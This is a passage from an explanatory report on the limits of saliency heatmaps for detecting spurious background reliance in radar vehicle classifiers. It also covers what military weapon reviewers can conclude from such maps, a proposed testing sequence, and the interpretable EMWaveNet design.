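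The blur is also an imperfect substitute for clutter because blurring removes fine detail, whereas grass in a radar image is full of speckle. An attribution method might therefore highlight grass more readily than it highlighted the blur, but it might do so even for a classifier that doesn't rely on the grass. An experiment could show which effect is stronger, and Li's method for adjusting clutter brightness would make it fairly simple. A laboratory could randomise the clutter brightness in every class, make it about a quarter brighter than usual for the T72 alone, and train a network on the resulting chips. It could train a second network on chips with a small bright point in one corner of every T72 chip, and a third on chips with neither feature.

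The laboratory could add the same feature to images of other vehicles and count how many each network then labels "T72", which would show whether the network relies on it. It could then show the heatmaps to radar analysts and to people with no radar training, without telling them which network was which. One suitable classifier already exists from the study that planted class-linked speckle in MSTAR backgrounds, though that study used the speckle to measure accuracy rather than to test heatmaps.

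Some spurious features in military imagery would resemble the tag, such as text that a camera prints on every frame, a faulty pixel in an infrared sensor, a fence post that always stands beside one vehicle, or a black strip where software has enlarged a chip. The evidence for heatmaps is better with these features, because each is confined to one place and a person can recognise it. Even so, experienced researchers overlooked the plainly visible blue borders around the aeroplanes until software had sorted the maps.

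## What a weapon reviewer could conclude from a heatmap

The main rules on reviewing weapons require a military to find out how a weapon will behave before using it. They do not mention heatmaps, but a supplier may offer them as part of the evidence.

### What the rules require

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states that develop or buy a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit it in some or all circumstances. The article does not prescribe a method of review. But the protocol also forbids attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, so a reviewer has good reason to ask whether a classifier recognises vehicles or the ground under them.

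The United States has not ratified the protocol and reviews weapons under its own rules. The main one on autonomy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires appropriate technology and data sources that the relevant staff can understand, audit and explain. The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2023) notes that the 2023 version added this requirement, and connects it with the rise of deep learning since the first version came out in 2012.

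The requirement is fairly loose because it names no particular kind of explanation, and what counts as appropriate depends on the consequences of an unintended attack or of outsiders interfering with the system. It also concerns what people can explain, so a supplier has arguably not met it if nobody on the programme can interpret the supplier's heatmaps. The mention of data sources may be more useful because it gives a reviewer grounds to ask for the collection records.

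The directive also requires realistic testing. Most fully autonomous weapons need senior approval before development and again before fielding, and a substantial change to the algorithms or the intended environment requires a new review. Weapons whose operators choose the targets do not need senior approval, but the explainability clause still applies to them. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so it may not apply to a surveillance drone that only points out possible tanks.

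A newer version of the directive may have replaced this text, so a reviewer should check which one is in force. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026).

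*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the version of a draft defence bill a Senate committee approved in June would require weapon systems to keep records of "target selection data and logic". The bill's passage was uncertain at the time, and it is unclear what would count as the logic of a neural network. A supplier might store a heatmap for each decision, but the image chip, the exact version of the network and the preprocessing settings would make a much better record. With those, investigators could repeat the decision and produce any heatmap they wanted.

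### Four uses for a heatmap

A heatmap can lead a reviewer to suspect a problem that nobody had suspected before. For this purpose, it only has to be right often enough to justify the checking, since a false lead wastes little more than time. Experiments in which people did not know about a planted feature gave mixed results. Heatmaps helped people notice that a classifier relied on snow, but did not lead them to reject one that relied on a tag, a stripe or a blurred background.

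A reviewer can also use a map to check a specific suspicion, for example that the classifier recognises the T72 by wet ground. This works only if maps from networks that use the feature differ from maps from networks that do not. Maps did highlight a planted tag in networks that relied on it, but often also in networks that did not. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, whose examples date from around 2018, Sheh and Monteath (2026) make much the same point as Colin and colleagues, that a saliency map identifies which parts of the input mattered but not how the system used them. Once the reviewer can name the feature, a more direct test is to put the T72 on dry ground and other vehicles on wet ground, and count how many answers change.

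Clearing a classifier is much harder, because the reviewer has to rule out spurious features that nobody has thought of. The impossibility theorems and the manipulation experiments both count against using maps to do so. Sheh and Monteath call an explanation a "post-hoc rationalisation" if it does not come from the decision process. Such an explanation can match the system's behaviour on familiar inputs and differ from it on others, and in general the only way to find out where it differs is to try more inputs. For compliance, they recommend explanations that come from the decision process, and extreme caution with systems that cannot provide them. The relevant evidence for clearance is therefore the classifier's accuracy on changed backgrounds and at new sites.

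The fourth use is explaining a single error after it has happened. Sheh and Monteath give the example of a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. The people in charge would want to know which parts of the image led to the answer. They would also want to know what in the training data caused the mistake, because that could indicate where the system will repeat it. A heatmap can help only with the first question. Investigators can check the heatmap by replacing the highlighted area of the image with something realistic and running the network again. If replacing a row of trees changes the answer from "tank" to "truck", the trees probably mattered in that image, though perhaps not in others.

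### How far one map should change a reviewer's mind

Suppose a classifier counts as faulty if it relies on the background enough to fail at a new site. Suppose also that maps look suspicious for 60% of faulty classifiers and for 40% of sound ones, and that the reviewer starts out thinking a fault is as likely as not. After a suspicious map, the probability of a fault is

$$\frac{0.60 \times 0.50}{0.60 \times 0.50 + 0.40 \times 0.50} = 0.60$$

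If 50 of 100 classifiers are faulty, and 30 of the faulty ones and 20 of the sound ones produce suspicious maps, then a classifier with a suspicious map has a 60% chance of being faulty. A reviewer who examined those 50 classifiers could find 30 faulty ones, compared with an expected 25 among 50 chosen at random. The 50 classifiers with clean maps would still include 20 faulty ones, so the chance of a fault after a clean map is 40%.

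Maps would have to be far better at exposing faults for a clean one to reduce the probability of a fault from 50% to 5%. If sound classifiers still got clean maps 60% of the time, faulty ones could get them only about 3% of the time.

Maps of the same network are not independent evidence, because they can share an unsuitable baseline or a coarse grid. Five suspicious maps would raise the probability from 50% to 88% if they were independent, but in practice the fifth may add almost nothing to the first.

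The 60% and 40% are invented. Nobody knows either rate for target recognition in radar, infrared or visible-light images, or what share of suppliers' classifiers are faulty. Both rates would depend on the attribution method, the spurious feature and the person reading the maps. The experiments with planted features do not provide these rates, since they mostly report how similar two maps are or how people rated a classifier.

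A laboratory could measure the rates by training perhaps 100 radar classifiers that rely on the ground and 100 that do not, then showing their maps to analysts. Researchers have trained this many networks on pictures of simple shapes, so the computing is feasible. Deciding which classifiers to call faulty is harder. In Li's measurements, clutter contributed to the class scores of every ordinary MSTAR network, so the laboratory would have to define a fault by how much accuracy a network loses when tested on new ground.

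### A review sequence for a radar classifier

The sequence below starts with what is cheap and ends with what is most informative.

| Step | Access the reviewer needs | What a supplier could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| List possible spurious features | Collection records, ideally the training chips | Records of secret or commercially valuable collections |
| Inspect maps from several methods | Weights for gradient methods, class scores for occlusion and RISE | The weights, and every output except the vehicle's name |
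| Scramble the weights | Weights that the reviewer can edit | The weights, by delivering a locked system |
| Blank out or swap backgrounds | A running classifier that accepts edited chips | A way to submit chips, or details of the preprocessing |
| Test in new scenes | The finished system, vehicles and test sites | The list of sites used for training |

The reviewer would start with the collection records, which can reveal a spurious feature before anyone runs the network. A table of vehicle types against sites, dates and sensor settings might show that the crew imaged every T72 on the same morning after rain. A reviewer who has the training chips could also train a small network on the backgrounds alone. If it does better than chance on chips from other collection runs, the backgrounds contain information about the class, although the supplier's network may not use it.

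The reviewer should choose the chips for the heatmaps at random from every class and include some misclassified ones, because a supplier who provides only finished heatmaps may have picked the most convincing. The reviewer should also use different kinds of attribution methods. Bauer and colleagues scored nine methods on how well their maps picked out the vehicle and the shadow, and methods of the same kind got similar scores. Agreement between two gradient methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between a gradient method and occlusion. They used the software's default settings throughout and write that the best settings for radar still need research, so the reviewer should at least record the baseline.

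The reviewer's access to the system limits which methods they can use. If the system returns only a vehicle's name and no scores, occlusion can reveal a patch's influence only when covering that patch changes the name.

Scrambling the weights rules out methods whose maps hardly depend on what the network has learned. A supplier who will not release the weights could run the test on the reviewer's chips, but the reviewer would have to trust the result. As a partial substitute, the reviewer could scramble the weights of a public network of the same design. This can show that a method fails on the design in general, but it gives no information about the supplier's own network.

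Swapping backgrounds is usually better than blanking them out, because the new chip looks more like a real one. The vehicle should keep its own shadow. The network may react to unnatural edges around a pasted vehicle, so the reviewer also needs a control. The reviewer can paste some vehicles onto other patches of the ground they came from and some onto ground from elsewhere. If accuracy falls equally on both, the pasting is probably to blame. If it falls only on the unfamiliar ground, the classifier depends on the background. The reviewer should keep the replacement backgrounds secret from the supplier.

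Tests in new scenes come closest to actual use. The number of sites matters more than the number of chips, because a thousand chips from one field still show only one kind of ground. If a classifier works at ten randomly chosen sites, the share of sites where it would fail could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% level of confidence, because

$$(1 - 0.26)^{10} \approx 0.05$$

The reviewer needs the list of training sites to be sure that a test site is new. A failure at a new site could be caused by the background or by a change in the vehicle's own echoes, and the earlier swaps can help separate the two. Such tests are also expensive. The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

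A reviewer needs the weights to produce gradient maps or run the scrambling test, but not to swap backgrounds or run field tests. A supplier who keeps the weights secret therefore mainly blocks the weaker evidence. A reviewer with little time could skip the heatmaps and still learn from background swaps whether the classifier depends on the ground. The buyer has the best chance of getting access to the weights before signing the contract.

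All of this applies to one version of the classifier. Retraining can change what a network relies on, so at least the background swaps would need to be repeated after the supplier's next update. The directive requires a new senior review only if the changed system falls outside what the earlier review approved, so a routine retraining might not trigger one.

### The case for heatmaps as a source of hypotheses

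Background swaps test only the features that someone thought to change. A reviewer who replaces the grass will not discover that the network recognises a truck by a black strip that the preprocessing software added to the edge of the chip. A heatmap might reveal this, because it covers the whole chip and the reviewer does not have to guess beforehand which features matter. Sorted heatmaps led researchers to the padded borders in the aeroplane photographs.

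Heatmaps are also quick to produce. A plain gradient map takes one backward pass, so a reviewer with the weights could map all 3,203 chips in the standard MSTAR test set in far less time than it takes to arrange one field trial. The 60% and 40% example slightly understates the value of maps used this way, because it counts each map only as suspicious or clean and ignores where the map is bright. If one corner is bright in hundreds of maps, the reviewer knows to edit that corner next, and the edit will show whether the network relies on it, even if the maps were unfaithful.

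Clean heatmaps could persuade a reviewer to leave out the later tests. A rule that a heatmap can justify adding a test but never removing one would prevent this.

### Classifiers that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use inherently interpretable models instead. As Bauer and colleagues summarise the argument, methods that explain a neural network afterwards do not accurately describe how it reaches decisions, and provide only summary statistics about how its predictions relate to the input. Rudin reasons that an explanation that matched the network perfectly would be equivalent to it, so people could use the explanation instead. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate.

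A decision tree is the usual example of an interpretable model. If a tree classified vehicles by length, width and the spacing of their brightest echoes, a reviewer could see exactly which measurements led to an answer, and the tree could not use the surrounding grass directly. But other software would first have to extract those measurements from a speckled image chip, and if that software were a neural network, the reviewer would face the original problem again.

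*EMWaveNet* proposes a radar classifier based on wave physics. Most networks use only the brightness of a SAR image, but the original data also record phase, the position of the returning wave within its cycle. EMWaveNet treats the whole chip as a wave and calculates how it would travel through a series of layers. Each layer has 256 by 256 points, and each point strengthens or weakens the wave and shifts its phase by learned amounts. The last layer contains ten marked regions, one for each vehicle type. Training concentrates the energy in the correct region, and the classifier predicts the vehicle type whose region receives the most energy.

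EMWaveNet, with 1.31 million parameters, identified 99.58% of the test chips. Fourteen ordinary networks, the smallest almost nine times as large, scored between 98.19% and 99.82%. This fits Rudin's view that an interpretable model need not be less accurate, at least on an easy test.

The parameters have a physical meaning, since they describe a wave passing through imaginary layers, but a list of 1.31 million phase shifts and strengths does not show a reviewer whether the network uses a turret or a patch of grass. Sheh and Monteath make the same point about ordinary networks, where printing out every weight is possible but does not give a useful explanation.

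The design does have one real advantage, although the paper does not use it for this purpose. Until the last step, the calculation only shifts, scales and adds waves. A reviewer could therefore send the vehicle and the ground through the network separately and add the results. If $v$ is the wave from the vehicle at some point in the last layer and $b$ is the wave from the ground, the energy there is

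$$|v + b|^2 = |v|^2 + |b|^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Re}(v\,\bar b)$$

where $\bar b$ is the complex conjugate of $b$, and $\mathrm{Re}$ takes the real part. If the waves have strengths of 3 and 1 and are in step, the energy is 16, made up of 9 from the vehicle, 1 from the ground and 6 from the two together. If they are exactly out of step, the last part is −6 and the energy is 4. This breakdown is exact and needs no baseline, which no heatmap of an ordinary deep network can offer. But the shared part belongs to neither the vehicle nor the ground alone, and dividing it between them would need an extra rule, as every attribution method does.

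The published tests do not show that EMWaveNet recognises the vehicles. Both the 2,200 training chips and the 547 test chips come from the 17-degree part of MSTAR, so this test is easier than the standard one, and the same ground probably appears in both sets. In another test, when added forest noise covered 90% of the target area, EMWaveNet still identified 59.5% of the chips, while the best of five other networks identified 35.6%. But the noise was confined to a central square 88 pixels wide. On a 128-pixel chip, that leaves an untouched frame covering more than half the area, nearly all of it ground or shadow, and other networks have identified most MSTAR vehicles from a much narrower frame.

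When the researchers added two chips together, EMWaveNet also recognised both vehicles in every pair, whereas the best other network did so in only 31% of pairs. This is impressive, but the chips came from the training set and each sum also contained two backgrounds, so the network may have recognised those instead of the vehicles. The paper reports no test on backgrounds alone and describes the network as being at an early stage. Until someone tests EMWaveNet with the backgrounds swapped, a reviewer has no more reason to clear it than an ordinary network with the same score.
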